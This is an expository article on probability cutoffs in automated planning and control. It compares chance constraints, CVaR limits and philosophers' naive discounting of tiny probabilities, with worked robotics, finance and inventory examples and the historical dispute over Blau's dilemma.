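# Probability cutoffs in automated planning and control: chance constraints, pruned search and what working systems show

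## What a probability cutoff does in a planner or controller

Automated planners and controllers choose actions whose results are uncertain. A car's motion planner can only estimate where the pedestrians are, and a chess program does not have time to examine every line of play. Many such systems use a probability cutoff, which is any rule that treats outcomes below a set probability as if they could not happen or did not matter. Some philosophers argue that all rational agents should follow a similar rule and ignore outcomes of negligible probability, so that tiny chances of vast value do not determine their choices. That debate relies mostly on thought experiments, but engineers have been building systems with cutoffs since the late 1950s. The behaviour of those systems is evidence on whether decisions stay stable near a cutoff, whether an opponent (or the optimizer itself) can exploit it,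 and how much it reduces safety.

Some philosophers propose ignoring very small probabilities to fix a problem in the standard theory of rational choice. Under that theory, an agent should choose the action with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In a case called Pascal's Mugging, a stranger promises a thousand quadrillion happy days in return for a little money. The promise is almost certainly empty, but a large enough payoff can make up for any fixed probability above zero, however small, so an agent following the theory should pay. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, traces the remedy to the eighteenth-century mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who wrote that "the cases which have a very small probability must be neglected". Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that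 an agent should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Nicholas Smith defends the weaker view that an agent may do this but need not. In the simplest version, which Kosonen calls naive discounting, the agent sets a probability threshold, assumes that no outcome below it will occur, and maximizes expected value over the rest.

Bernoulli's own puzzle, the St. Petersburg game, shows how a cutoff changes an expected value. A player flips a fair coin until it lands heads and wins $2ⁿ, where n is the number of flips. The chance of winning on flip n is 1/2ⁿ, so every possible length of game adds $1 to the expected value, and the sum grows without limit. A cutoff makes the sum finite by ignoring game lengths less likely than some threshold. The French naturalist Buffon set the threshold at 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy 56-year-old man dies within a day, according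 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The St. Petersburg Paradox*. Only games of up to thirteen flips are at least that likely, so the game is worth about $13. Condorcet's threshold of 1 in 144,768 gives about $17, and Monton's suggestion of 1 in 2 quadrillion gives about $50.

### The chance constraint

Engineers describe these problems in terms of states and actions. The state is everything about the situation that the system needs to choose an action, such as a robot's position and speed. An action leads to an outcome distribution, which is a set of possible next states with a probability for each. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Much of control theory uses a linear model like the one in *A characteristic function framework for chance constraint programming* (2026), which in slightly different notation is sₖ₊₁ = Asₖ + Buₖ + Gwₖ. Here sₖ is the state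 at step k, uₖ is the action and wₖ is a random disturbance, such as a gust of wind. A, B and G are known matrices that determine how strongly each affects the next state.

The most common assumption is that the disturbance follows a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve. The standard deviation, σ, measures the curve's width. About 68% of values fall within one σ of the mean, 95% within two and 99.7% within three. The curve is very low far from the mean, but it never reaches zero. A controller that faces Gaussian gusts therefore cannot guarantee that a drone will never touch a wall, because a gust strong enough to push it there is always possible, however improbable. This problem can also affect limits on the controller's own commands. In *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026), the commands respond to the random disturbances, so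 they too can take any value, and a hard limit on them is impossible.

The way out is to require safety with high probability. Charnes, Cooper and Symonds (1958), in *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*, were scheduling the production of heating oil, where the weather and the demand are uncertain and the company must keep a minimum in stock (Symonds worked for Esso). Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, presented a general method for finding decision rules, or policies, under such uncertainty. Its central requirement, the chance constraint, looks like this in present-day notation:

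P(g(x, w) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

The decision is x and the random quantity is w. The function g is zero or negative when the outcome is acceptable, for example when heating oil stocks cover demand. The risk budget δ is the highest probability of failure that the constraint permits. Charnes and Cooper (1963) state explicitly in *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* that the method allows violations up to the specified limit.

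Suppose a delivery robot drives along a wall. It plans to keep a distance x from the wall, and its position error towards the wall, w, is Gaussian with mean zero and σ = 10 cm. The robot touches the wall when w exceeds x, so g(x, w) = w − x, and the constraint becomes P(w ≤ x) ≥ 1 − δ. Write Φ(z) for the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. Then P(w ≤ x) = Φ(x/σ), and solving for x gives

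x ≥ σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − δ)

For δ = 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, so the robot must plan to stay 23.3 cm away. The distance is 16.4 cm for a δ of 5%, 30.9 cm for one in a thousand, and 47.5 cm for one in a million. Because this fixed safety margin accounts for all the randomness, an ordinary optimizer can solve the remaining problem.

Some features of this small case carry over to large ones. If a path closer to the wall is shorter, the optimizer will choose a margin of exactly 23.3 cm and use the whole 1%, because a wider margin would lengthen the path and the extra safety isn't part of its objective. The margin also grows slowly as δ shrinks. Going from one in a hundred to one in a million adds only 24 cm. This depends on the thin tails of the Gaussian, and the extra 24 cm would reduce the risk much less if the real errors have fatter tails. The constraint also treats a scrape and a crash alike.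 Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which averages the loss over the worst cases, accounts for severity, and for Gaussian errors it only changes the multiplier on σ, according to *Gaussian behaviors and stochastic data-driven control* (2026).

Such a simple formula is also somewhat unusual. Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, review methods for solving chance-constrained problems and suggest that a single constraint with Gaussian errors may be the only easy case. In general, even checking whether a plan meets the constraint requires an integral over many dimensions, which is computationally intractable. Most practical systems therefore use approximations, so their actual risk can differ from the δ the designer chose.

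### Four kinds of cutoff

The chance constraint belongs to the most cautious family of cutoffs, those that cap the probability of failure. The vehicle planner in *U-OBCA* (2026), for example, takes a maximum collision probability α and looks for a trajectory that keeps a minimum distance from each obstacle, at each moment, with probability at least 1 − α. Improbable collisions stay in the model, because the planner has to count them to show that their total probability is within the limit. Once it is, they drop out of the constraint but usually stay in the objective, since the controller minimizes an expected cost over the whole distribution. A collision adds to that cost only to the extent that the designer has included its damage.

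Forward pruning, by contrast, drops options that a quick evaluation judges unlikely to be best. A chess program with thirty legal moves may look briefly at each, judge that a queen sacrifice is very unlikely to turn out best, and drop it to search the other moves more deeply. Since nothing in chess is random, the probability here is how likely the program's quick judgement is to be right. The sacrifice stays in the model, because the rules still allow it, and it may come up again on the next turn. But it is left out of the objective, so the value of the position is computed without it. Game programs also discard moves after proving that they cannot affect the result, which is safe and involves no probability cutoff.

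Determinization removes outcomes from the model itself. Suppose a robot arm picks up a block nine times in ten and drops it otherwise. A planner that keeps only the most likely outcome will plan as if the arm never drops the block. If the block does fall, the system replans from where it landed. *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) follows this general scheme, giving a deterministic version of the problem to FF, an ordinary planner, and replanning when needed. A variant drops the probabilities but keeps every outcome, turning each into a separate action the planner can choose. If an action has three outcomes with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, a planner that keeps only the most likely one discards outcomes with a combined probability of 60%.

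The remaining kind of cutoff is a threshold that triggers action. A satellite operator might move a satellite whenever the computed probability of a collision exceeds 1 in 10,000, burning fuel to avoid a 1 in 9,000 risk but staying on course at 1 in 11,000. Below the threshold, the collision stays in the model, and the operator keeps updating its probability as new tracking data come in. As with a cap on failure, the possible collision drops out only from the constraint, here the rule that requires the operator to act. But a planner with a cap searches for the best plan that stays within it, while an operator using a trigger keeps the existing plan until the probability crosses the threshold.

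Naive discounting most closely resembles determinization, since in both the agent reasons with a model that leaves out improbable outcomes. But determinization can discard outcomes with a probability of 10% or more, whereas the philosophers' thresholds are 1 in 10,000 or lower.

### Stability, exploitability and safety cost

A cutoff is stable if small changes in the estimated probabilities, or in how the problem is described, barely change the decision, and if a plan that looks right now still looks right a step later. The St. Petersburg game is fairly stable when the threshold changes. Moving it from Buffon's value to Monton's, eleven orders of magnitude, only raises the price from $13 to $50, because the prizes grow exactly as fast as their probabilities shrink. If the prize were $4ⁿ, the same move would raise the price from about $16,000 to more than $2 quadrillion. Any rule with a sharp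 cutoff has this weakness to some degree. Kosonen doubts that any threshold rules out all the objectionable choices and no others, though a deliberately vague threshold might reduce the problem.

Whether an outcome falls below the cutoff also depends on how finely outcomes are described. Every particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10⁶⁷, so an agent that lists the orders separately will ignore every possible outcome. Smith's reply is to let the threshold vary from one decision to the next. Control engineers face a similar problem when they divide a journey into time steps. *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2025) points out that limiting the risk at each step does not limit the risk of the whole journey to the same figure.

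A cutoff may be exploited if someone, or something, has a reason to push risk below it. Even so, cutoffs are attractive in large part because they resist exploitation. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), a machine that wants only paperclips gives in to a threat against all the paperclips in the universe, although it puts the chance that the threat is genuine at about 10⁻¹². Razdan, in *Bounding the Long Tail*, proposes that artificial agents discard any outcome less probable than a breakdown of their own reasoning, and concludes that this makes them immune to such threats. The argument is purely theoretical, with experiments left for future work. It seems sound against this one attack, provided the probability the agent assigns to the threat being genuine really does fall below the cutoff.

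But a cutoff opens the agent to a different attack. Suppose the agent holds a ticket for a gamble whose prize is just probable enough to count, and a preliminary coin flip is added to decide whether the gamble takes place. The overall probability of the prize now falls below the threshold, so the agent will sell its ticket for next to nothing. If the coin flip then lets the gamble go ahead, the prize counts again, and the agent will pay to get the ticket back. Philosophers call this a money pump, and Kosonen regards it as perhaps the hardest problem for every version of the proposal. In engineering, an ordinary optimizer can exploit a cutoff without an adversary. The delivery robot's optimizer used up the entire 1% simply by finding the best-scoring plan that the rule allowed. If the computed 1% understates the true risk, the search will tend to select the plans whose risk is most understated.

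A cutoff's effect on safety is the harm caused when ignored outcomes occur, compared with the harm the same system would have caused with a stricter cutoff or none. In one of Kosonen's cases, someone fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. The shot seems acceptable when assessed for each person separately, because each enjoys a moment of excitement and runs a negligible risk from the falling bullet, yet the bullet will very probably hit somebody. Risks can add up in the same way across a fleet of vehicles, each with its own small risk budget. But a stricter cutoff can also keep a system from doing its job. At one in a million per wall, the delivery robot needs 47.5 cm on both sides and cannot enter a corridor that people would walk through without thinking. A fair comparison has to count failed deliveries as well as collisions.

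### What different kinds of evidence can show

A mathematical proof covers every system that meets its assumptions, including events too rare to observe in a trial, but it cannot show that a real system meets those assumptions. The classic results of Charnes and Cooper assume normal distributions with known parameters. Díaz-García and Caro-Lopera (2025), in *A generalisation of the chance-constrained Charnes-Cooper approach*, consider this assumption very restrictive and replace it with a broader family of distributions and with parameters estimated from samples.

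Simulations test whether an algorithm delivers the risk level its designers intended, but the simulated errors usually come from a distribution the designers picked, so a good result provides little information about a real sensor's errors. Hardware trials have real errors but far fewer runs. If a system completes n independent runs without a failure, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. It therefore takes about 300 runs without a failure to support a claim that the rate is below 1%, and about three million to support a claim that it is below one in a million.

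Competitions and matches test complete systems on problems their designers did not choose, and in a match an opponent also looks for weaknesses. It is hard to tell how much the cutoff contributed to a result, because the winner and loser differ in many other ways. A controlled experiment can show the cutoff's effect by changing only the cutoff, but only for the settings tested.

Operating records come from systems whose failures have real consequences, but they can't show whether a successful preventive action was needed. For example, once a satellite has moved out of the way, nobody can observe whether it would have been hit. Accident investigations can reconstruct, sometimes second by second, how a system came to disregard the object it then hit. But they begin from a crash, so investigators see none of the journeys on which the same rule did no harm.

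## Limiting the chance of harm compared with ignoring improbable outcomes

Naive discounting and a chance constraint both depend on a small probability that somebody has to choose, so it is easy to take one for a version of the other. But they put that probability in different places. Write v(o) for the value of an outcome o, and p(o) for its probability under a given plan. Naive discounting tells the agent to pick the plan with the highest

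E[V | N] = Σ p(o)·v(o) / Σ p(o), with both sums over outcomes where p(o) ≥ t

Here t is the threshold, and N is the event that some outcome at or above it occurs. The division, a step that Kosonen describes as conditionalizing, is needed because the remaining probabilities no longer add up to one. A chance-constrained planner solves a different problem:

maximize E[V] subject to P(L > 0) ≤ δ

L is the loss, which is positive when the plan does harm. A planner with a CVaR limit solves

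maximize E[V] subject to CVaR_α(L) ≤ c

where c is the highest average loss that the designer accepts in the worst fraction α of cases. To calculate CVaR, one first finds the value-at-risk, VaR_α(L), which is the smallest figure that the loss exceeds with probability at most α. CVaR is then the average over the tail that begins there. (Some authors quote α as the size of the tail, such as 1%, and others as a confidence level, such as 99%. Here it is always the size of the tail.)

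### Improbable gains stay in the objective

Suppose a planner can choose between a steady job that earns 10 and a long shot that earns a trillion with a probability of one in a billion and otherwise nothing. The long shot has an expected value of 1,000. A planner that uses naive discounting with a threshold of one in a million values the long shot at zero and takes the steady job. A chance-constrained planner takes the long shot, because its objective still includes the trillion. The long shot harms nobody, so it satisfies the constraint however small δ is. A CVaR limit doesn't change this choice, because it also restricts only L.

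A chance constraint therefore doesn't protect against Pascal's mugger. The designer could count losing the handful of coins as a harm, but then the constraint would also forbid ordinary purchases such as lunch.

The comparison changes when the improbable outcome is a harm. Suppose a job earns 11 but carries a one-in-a-billion chance of losing a trillion. Naive discounting values it at 11 and ranks it above the steady job. The chance constraint also permits it, so the decision depends on what the designer put in the objective. If the objective includes the catastrophe, the expected value is about −989 and the planner rejects the job. If it covers only the earnings, much as the delivery robot's objective covered only the length of its path, the planner accepts. The job's 1% CVaR is 10⁻⁹ × 10¹² / 0.01 = 100,000, so a CVaR limit with any c below 100,000 forbids the job outright.

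A loss of ℓ with a probability p smaller than α has a CVaR of pℓ/α. Even a tiny probability therefore matters if the loss is large enough, and this is the feature of expected value that the philosophers wanted to escape. The original mugger promised vast happiness. One who threatens vast harm instead can push the CVaR of refusing past any limit, which leaves paying as the only permitted plan. An agent that uses naive discounting is not swayed by either the promise or the threat.

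Kosonen considers other versions of discounting, such as Tail Discounting, more plausible than the naive one. According to a *Summary* of the thesis's final chapter, Tail Discounting ignores the very best and very worst outcomes. CVaR, by contrast, averages the worst outcomes. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* lists the objection that very improbable events are sometimes important, and a second one about choices that involve only probabilities below the threshold. Naive discounting cannot rank two plans that differ only in their negligible risks, but a chance-constrained planner can if its objective includes the harm.

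Uncapped gains also cause trouble in finance, even without far-fetched prizes. *The Interplay between Utility and Risk in Portfolio Selection* (Baggiani, Herdegen and Khan, 2025) considers an investor who borrows at the safe rate to buy a bond that occasionally defaults. For example, suppose each 100 borrowed earns a net 10, except that one time in a thousand it loses 50. The expected profit is 9.94, so an investor who maximizes expected wealth will borrow as much as the rules allow. A VaR limit at 1% allows any amount, because the probability of default is only 0.1%. A CVaR limit at 1% does too, because the worst 1% of cases consists of 0.1% defaults and 0.9% ordinary gains, which average a gain of 4.

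Baggiani and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, when this kind of problem has a solution in every market without free profits. Either the utility function or the risk measure must eventually penalize any position with a possible loss as the investor scales it up. Expected wealth, VaR and CVaR lack this property. Logarithmic utility has it, and so does the entropic risk measure, which weights losses exponentially. They do not conclude that VaR and CVaR are unsuitable, because a particular market may contain no such bond. With Gaussian returns, the limits work as long as the best available ratio of expected excess return to standard deviation is below a threshold. At the 1% level, that threshold is 2.33 for VaR and 2.67 for CVaR. The failure of the CVaR limit also depends on gains offsetting losses within the tail. If L counts only losses and is never below zero, the bond's CVaR is 5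 per 100 borrowed, so the limit does cap the borrowing.

### A probability limit takes no account of severity

Consider two plans and a risk budget of 1%.

| Plan | Chance of failure | Loss if it fails | Expected loss | Allowed at δ = 1%? | CVaR of worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9% | 1,000 | 9 | Yes | 900 |
| B | 1.1% | 1 | 0.011 | No | 1 |

The chance constraint permits plan A, whose expected loss is about 800 times plan B's, and forbids plan B. Including the losses in the objective doesn't make plan B eligible, because the planner compares expected values only among plans that satisfy the constraint. Naive discounting with a threshold of 1% does little better. It ignores A's possible failure but counts B's, so it prefers A by a margin of 0.011.

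The worst 1% of cases under plan A consists of the 0.9% in which it loses 1,000 and another 0.1% in which it loses nothing, so its CVaR, the average loss over those cases, is 900. Under plan B, every case in the worst 1% loses 1, so its CVaR is 1. Any CVaR limit of at least 1 but below 900 therefore allows B and rules out A. CVaR also changes gradually where the chance constraint switches from satisfied to violated. If A's failure probability rises from 0.9% to 1.1%, its CVaR goes from 900 to 1,000. However, CVaR doesn't distinguish plan B from a plan that loses 1 every time, so the expected value in the objective has to account for that difference.

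An optimizer can exploit the fact that a chance constraint limits the probability of failure but not its severity. In *Comparison of various risk measures for an optimal portfolio* (2019), a value-at-risk (VaR) limit allows an investor to miss a target with a set probability, and the investor chooses in which circumstances to miss it. The best choice is to insure against moderately bad outcomes and leave only the worst uninsured, because they cost the most to insure. Better probability estimates would not prevent this, because the probabilities are already correct.

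This contrast between the two kinds of limit does not always hold. *On the equivalence between Value-at-Risk- and Expected Shortfall-based risk measures* (2020) is about companies that care only about their surplus (expected shortfall is another name for CVaR). With a VaR limit, such a company runs far less risk in most financial conditions than it would without one.

### Axioms for a robot's risk measure

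Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, ask which ways of measuring risk are reasonable at all. They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that makes each owner deposit enough money to cover the costs a robot may cause. A risk measure ρ converts the random cost Z into the size of the deposit, and six axioms describe how a sensible agency would set it:

- Monotonicity: if one robot costs at least as much as another in every situation, its deposit is at least as large.
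- Translation invariance: a fixed extra charge raises the deposit by exactly that amount.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every cost doubles the deposit.
- Subadditivity: ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′), so two robots together need no more than the sum of their separate deposits.
- Comonotone additivity: if the two costs always rise and fall together, the joint deposit equals that sum.
- Law invariance: robots with the same distribution of costs need the same deposit.

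In finance, a risk measure is called coherent if it satisfies the first four axioms. CVaR satisfies all six. A chance constraint is equivalent to requiring VaR_δ(L) ≤ 0, and VaR satisfies every axiom except subadditivity.

The failure appears with two robots that break down independently, each with plan A's 0.9% chance of costing 1,000. At the 1% level, each robot's VaR is zero, so neither needs a deposit. But the chance that at least one breaks down is 1.8%, so the VaR of the pair is 1,000. An owner could avoid the deposit by registering the robots separately. With CVaR, the deposits are 900 for each robot and about 1,008 for the pair, so separate registration saves nothing.

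Majumdar and Pavone illustrate VaR's insensitivity to severity by comparing two controllers. The first has a cost of 1, 2 or 3, and the second a cost of 1, 1.99 or 10 billion, in both cases with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. VaR at the 30% level is 2 for the first and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimizes VaR accepts a 20% chance of a 10-billion loss to lower VaR by 0.01. None of the six axioms refers to severity, but VaR fails the subadditivity axiom, and the measures that satisfy all six are sensitive to severity because each is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels.

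Every coherent measure also equals the highest expected cost over some set of probability distributions. For CVaR at 1%, the set contains every distribution that multiplies no outcome's probability by more than 100. Raising Plan A's probability of failure from 0.9% to 90% gives the 900 in the table. Using a coherent measure therefore provides some protection against errors in the assumed distribution, as long as that distribution gives the dangerous outcome a nonzero probability.

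Naive discounting violates even monotonicity, which Kosonen calls Statewise Dominance. For example, one lottery pays $100 in half of all cases, and a second adds a different tiny bonus to each winning case. The second lottery pays more in every winning case and the same in every losing one, but each of its prizes is unique and may be too improbable to count. In that case, the agent considers only the losing outcome and values the better lottery at zero.

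The axioms don't specify how cautious to be. Expected cost and worst-case cost both satisfy all six, though Majumdar and Pavone remark that an autonomous car planning for the worst case would never leave the garage. They also concede that their interpretation of the axioms requires costs in money, and that subadditivity makes less sense for low-level control. For instance, a humanoid robot can't keep its torso upright and its gaze on a target as two separate tasks. Another limit they acknowledge is that a CVaR constraint on a final cost can rule out a plan today that it would allow in every situation that might arise tomorrow.

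### The case for a plain probability limit

Majumdar and Pavone accept chance constraints for yes-or-no events such as collisions. If every failure causes the same loss ℓ, a CVaR limit of c (below ℓ) is equivalent to a chance constraint that keeps the failure probability at or below δ = αc/ℓ.

When losses do vary, the planner often has no good information about them. Much of the robotics work measures severity by how far the robot's shape overlaps an obstacle's, which is easy to compute in a simulator. But how badly a car injures a pedestrian depends far more on its speed than on whether the computed overlap is 5 cm or 10 cm. A CVaR limit on overlap may therefore put a precise bound on a poor measure of harm, while a chance constraint requires only a definition of contact.

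A probability limit is also easier to audit than a limit on CVaR. About 300 runs without a failure support a failure rate below 1%, but they put no bound on CVaR unless the loss is capped, because a single unseen failure could cause an arbitrarily large loss. A satellite operator with a fixed collision threshold can at least show afterwards that it followed the rule, without having to put a monetary value on the debris a collision would create.

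The hardest problem for CVaR is probably estimating the tail. A chance constraint requires an estimate of where the worst 1% of outcomes begins, while CVaR also requires an estimate of how bad outcomes are throughout that 1%. If the planner uses a bell curve, CVaR loses its extra sensitivity to the tail and acts like a chance constraint with a smaller δ. The delivery robot's margin at 1% grows from 23.3 cm to 26.7 cm, which a chance constraint with a δ of about 0.4% would also produce. If the planner uses samples instead, it needs many of them, because only about one in a hundred falls in the worst 1%.

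### Choices in recent robotics

Many recent controllers use CVaR, but not always out of concern for severity. *Data-driven Koopman MPC using Mixed Stochastic-Deterministic Tubes* (2025) uses it because the plans that satisfy a chance constraint generally form a non-convex set, which is hard to optimize over, and CVaR gives a conservative convex approximation. *Risk Aware Safe Control with Multi-Modal Sensing for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance* (2025) uses it for the same reason and also to measure tail risk. Two papers on steering robots among moving obstacles, *Safe Navigation in Uncertain Crowded Environments Using Risk Adaptive CVaR Barrier Functions* (2025) and *DiffCVaR* (2026), cite the axioms as their reason. The average of a tail is never below the point where the tail begins, so VaR_δ(L) ≤ CVaR_δ(L). In all of these systems, a plan that keeps CVaR at or below zero therefore also satisfies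 the chance constraint.

Ren, Ahn and Kamgarpour (2025) provide the cleanest comparison in *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning with Multimodal Environmental Uncertainty*. They planned a car's path through two intersections from a real driving dataset, using either a chance constraint or a CVaR constraint, each with a risk budget of 5%. They modelled other vehicles' positions as a mixture of bell curves, one for each thing a driver might do, such as turning or going straight. They then checked the plans against 100,000 fresh predictions. At the first intersection, the chance-constrained plan entered another vehicle's protective zone in 0.045% of cases and the CVaR plan in 0.015%. At the second, the figures were 0.334% and 0.131%. The CVaR plans made less progress along the road.

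However, the car's average intrusion hardly changed, at 4.5 cm against 4.0 cm in the first scene and 3.7 cm against 3.6 cm in the second. CVaR mostly made violations rarer and did little to make them milder because, as with the delivery robot, a chance constraint with a smaller δ would have produced the same plans within each bell curve. When Ren and colleagues added a margin for errors in the estimated curves, the CVaR plan's average intrusion in the first scene fell to 1 cm, but at a violation rate of 0.004%, that average is based on about four cases.

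*Distributed Stochastic Optimal Control for Pattern-Oriented Swarms* (2026) reports that drones survived more often with CVaR than with a chance constraint, but used more energy. In simulations of drones flying among 20 moving obstacles, with 50 trials per method, 99.6% survived with CVaR, 98.1% with a chance constraint and 96.4% with a method that ignored uncertainty. Average energy use was 213, 168 and 120 joules, respectively. With 20 stationary obstacles, no drones were lost with either risk-aware method, and CVaR still used more energy. Part of the difference in survival is unrelated to severity, because the chance-constrained version used a straight-line approximation of the obstacle's boundary, to which the paper attributes some of its losses, while the CVaR version drew random samples. The comparison also doesn't show how many drones a chance constraint with a smaller δ would have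 saved for the same extra energy.

*Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty* (Enwerem, Baras and Belta, 2026) reports a larger gap. A simulated robot arm had to push a box into a slot with 8.75 mm of clearance on each side, and its estimate of the slot's position had a standard deviation of 12 mm. With a CVaR limit on the worst 5% of cases, it succeeded 82% of the time, against 50% for a baseline that the paper calls chance-constrained. This is very weak evidence about chance constraints, because the baseline checked safety only at the average estimated position of the slot, so its constraint included no probability of failure. Each configuration also had only 11 trials, and 50% is not a whole number of successes out of 11. The CVaR controller represented its uncertainty with 16 samples, so its "worst 5%" was the single worst sample. Enwerem and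 colleagues acknowledge that they compared complete controllers and did not isolate the effect of CVaR.

A designer can choose how to handle risk separately for each rule a system follows. In *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, Wongpiromsarn (2026) gives each driving rule its own measure of violation, risk measure and threshold. The collision rule might use CVaR over the kinetic energy transferred in a crash, while a less serious rule uses VaR. Each rule scores a trajectory by max(ρ − γ, 0), the amount by which its risk ρ exceeds the threshold γ. This stops the car from pursuing ever smaller reductions in collision risk at the expense of everything else. But it also reintroduces a cutoff on harm, because two routes whose collision risks are both below γ count as equally safe, even if one is ten times as risky as the other.

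## Proofs about information and consistency over time

The comparisons so far concerned a planner that chooses once. Most planners choose repeatedly and learn something between choices, so "safe with 90% probability" can refer to the probability before or after they learn it. Small worked examples and proofs are useful here because this ambiguity arises even when the planner knows every probability exactly.

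### When free information has a negative value

In ordinary decision theory, free information can't make a decision maker worse off on average. The usual argument, given in lecture notes for the University of Illinois' *ECE 307* course, is that at worst the decision maker does what it would have done anyway, and the information is worth nothing. *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* defines the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) as the expected gain from knowing in advance how every uncertain event will turn out. No survey can be worth more than this. The expected gain from an imperfect source is the expected value of sample information (EVSI), so the ordinary rule is EVPI ≥ EVSI ≥ 0.

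Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example of a chance-constrained problem in which the expected value of sample information (EVSI) is negative and the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is lower still, reversing the usual order of EVPI ≥ EVSI ≥ 0. A planner that relied on these figures would pay to avoid a survey and pay more to avoid perfect information.

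The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is also negative in a small stock problem. Demand is 1 with probability 95% and 10 with probability 5%. The planner must order enough stock to meet demand with a probability of at least 90%, and the cost equals the amount ordered. An order of 1 meets demand 95% of the time, so the planner orders 1 at a cost of 1. Now suppose the planner learns the demand before ordering and applies the same constraint to what it now knows. It still orders 1 if demand is 1, but it must order 10 if demand is 10, because any smaller order would certainly fall short. The expected cost rises to 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45, so the EVPI is 1 − 1.45 = −0.45.

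One example of sample information is a survey that detects four out of five surges in demand and never raises a false alarm. It reports a surge 4% of the time, and the planner then orders 10. Otherwise the chance of a surge drops to about 1%, and the planner orders 1. The expected cost is 1.36 and the EVSI is −0.36, which gives Blau's ordering. The second half of that ordering depends on the survey, however. A survey that detected every surge but also raised a false alarm on 5% of ordinary days would raise the expected cost to about 1.88, so it would be worth even less than perfect information.

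The usual argument assumes that an informed decision maker can still take the old decision. It fails here because learning the demand can make that decision inadmissible. Before the demand is known, a stock of 1 carries a 5% risk of a shortage, which is within the 10% limit. Once the demand is known, the risk is either 0% or 100%, and 100% exceeds the limit.

### Two readings of the same constraint

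The planner could instead apply the constraint to its whole policy, counting all the demands it might have observed. The cheapest deterministic policy is then to order 1 when demand is 1 and nothing when demand is 10. It fails 5% of the time, which is within the limit, and costs 0.95 on average.

| | Expected cost | Demand met | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 1 | 95% | |
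| Informed, constraint applied afresh | 1.45 | 100% | −0.45 |
| Informed, constraint on the whole policy | 0.95 | 95% | 0.05 |

Reapplying the constraint gives up the guarantee that free information does no harm. The extra 0.45 lets the planner meet demand every time, but the designer asked for only 90% and the objective doesn't count the improvement.

Under the whole-policy reading, information is never harmful, because the old policy stays admissible. But the designer gives up protection in the particular case. The planner stocks nothing exactly when demand is known to be 10, and the justification is that the policy would have done well on days that didn't happen. Few people would accept that justification if the stock were a hospital's blood supply. Like the investor who left only the worst outcomes uninsured, the optimizer places the permitted failures where success costs the most. If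 it may randomize, it also uses up the rest of the failure budget by sometimes ordering nothing on ordinary days, which lowers the cost to 0.90.

Neither reading accounts for the cost of a shortage. Suppose the planner instead pays a fixed price for each shortage, with no constraint. At a price of 90, it orders 1 when uninformed, for an expected total of 1 + 0.05 × 90 = 5.5. When informed it always meets demand, for 1.45, so the information is worth 4.05. With and without the information, this planner places the same orders as the one that applies the constraint afresh, but it would pay up to 4.05 to get the information, while the other would pay up to 0.45 to avoid it. At a price of 5, the planner orders nothing when it learns that a surge is coming, as under the whole-policy reading, and the information is worth 0.05. The 90% requirement doesn't determine which of these planners the designer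 should build, because an order of 1 is the best uninformed choice at any price between about 1.05 and 180.

### The dispute over Blau's result

Charnes and Cooper (1975), in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis*, split the dilemma into two parts, the reversed order and the negative values. They presented the dilemma as something Blau believed followed, and complained that the broader objections about Bayesian and classical statistics were "only adumbrated rather than developed in detail".

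Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981) broadened the criticism a few years later in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*. They compared chance constraints with stochastic programming with recourse, in which the planner can correct a bad outcome afterwards and includes the expected cost of the correction in its objective. Building on Garstka's distinction between mathematical and economic equivalence, they argued that moving from recourse to chance constraints loses much of what makes the model useful in practice. The planner with a shortage price of 90 illustrates the distinction, since it places the same orders as a constrained planner but assigns a forecast a value of the opposite sign. Hogan and colleagues also reviewed published applications, found little evidence that people were using chance constraints with the necessary care, and called the method "seriously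 deficient as a modeling technique".

Charnes and Cooper replied in *Response to "Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming"* (1983) that their critics had drawn a general condemnation from a very simple artificial example, and that the analysis of it was "itself in error". Hogan and colleagues called that issue "only tangential" in *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response* (1984) and kept their conclusions.

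The remaining question was whether a chance-constrained problem is equivalent to an ordinary utility problem. If it is, the anomaly should disappear under the right utility function. Jagannathan (1985), in *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models*, considered a decision maker who knows the form of a distribution but not its parameters, and who can observe a sample before deciding. The paper used Bayesian methods to derive formulas for the expected value of sample information (EVSI) in recourse models, and obtained similar results for chance-constrained models by assuming a utility function. LaValle (1987), in *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”*, objected that the resulting utility problem is not equivalent to the original. The anomaly may therefore be absent from the new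 problem without this refuting Blau's example.

In one part of the dispute, LaValle claimed that the utility function had to be linear in one of the probabilities it depends on, and Jagannathan's *Response* offered a counterexample. *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (Nau, 1987) then re-examined the exchange and used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

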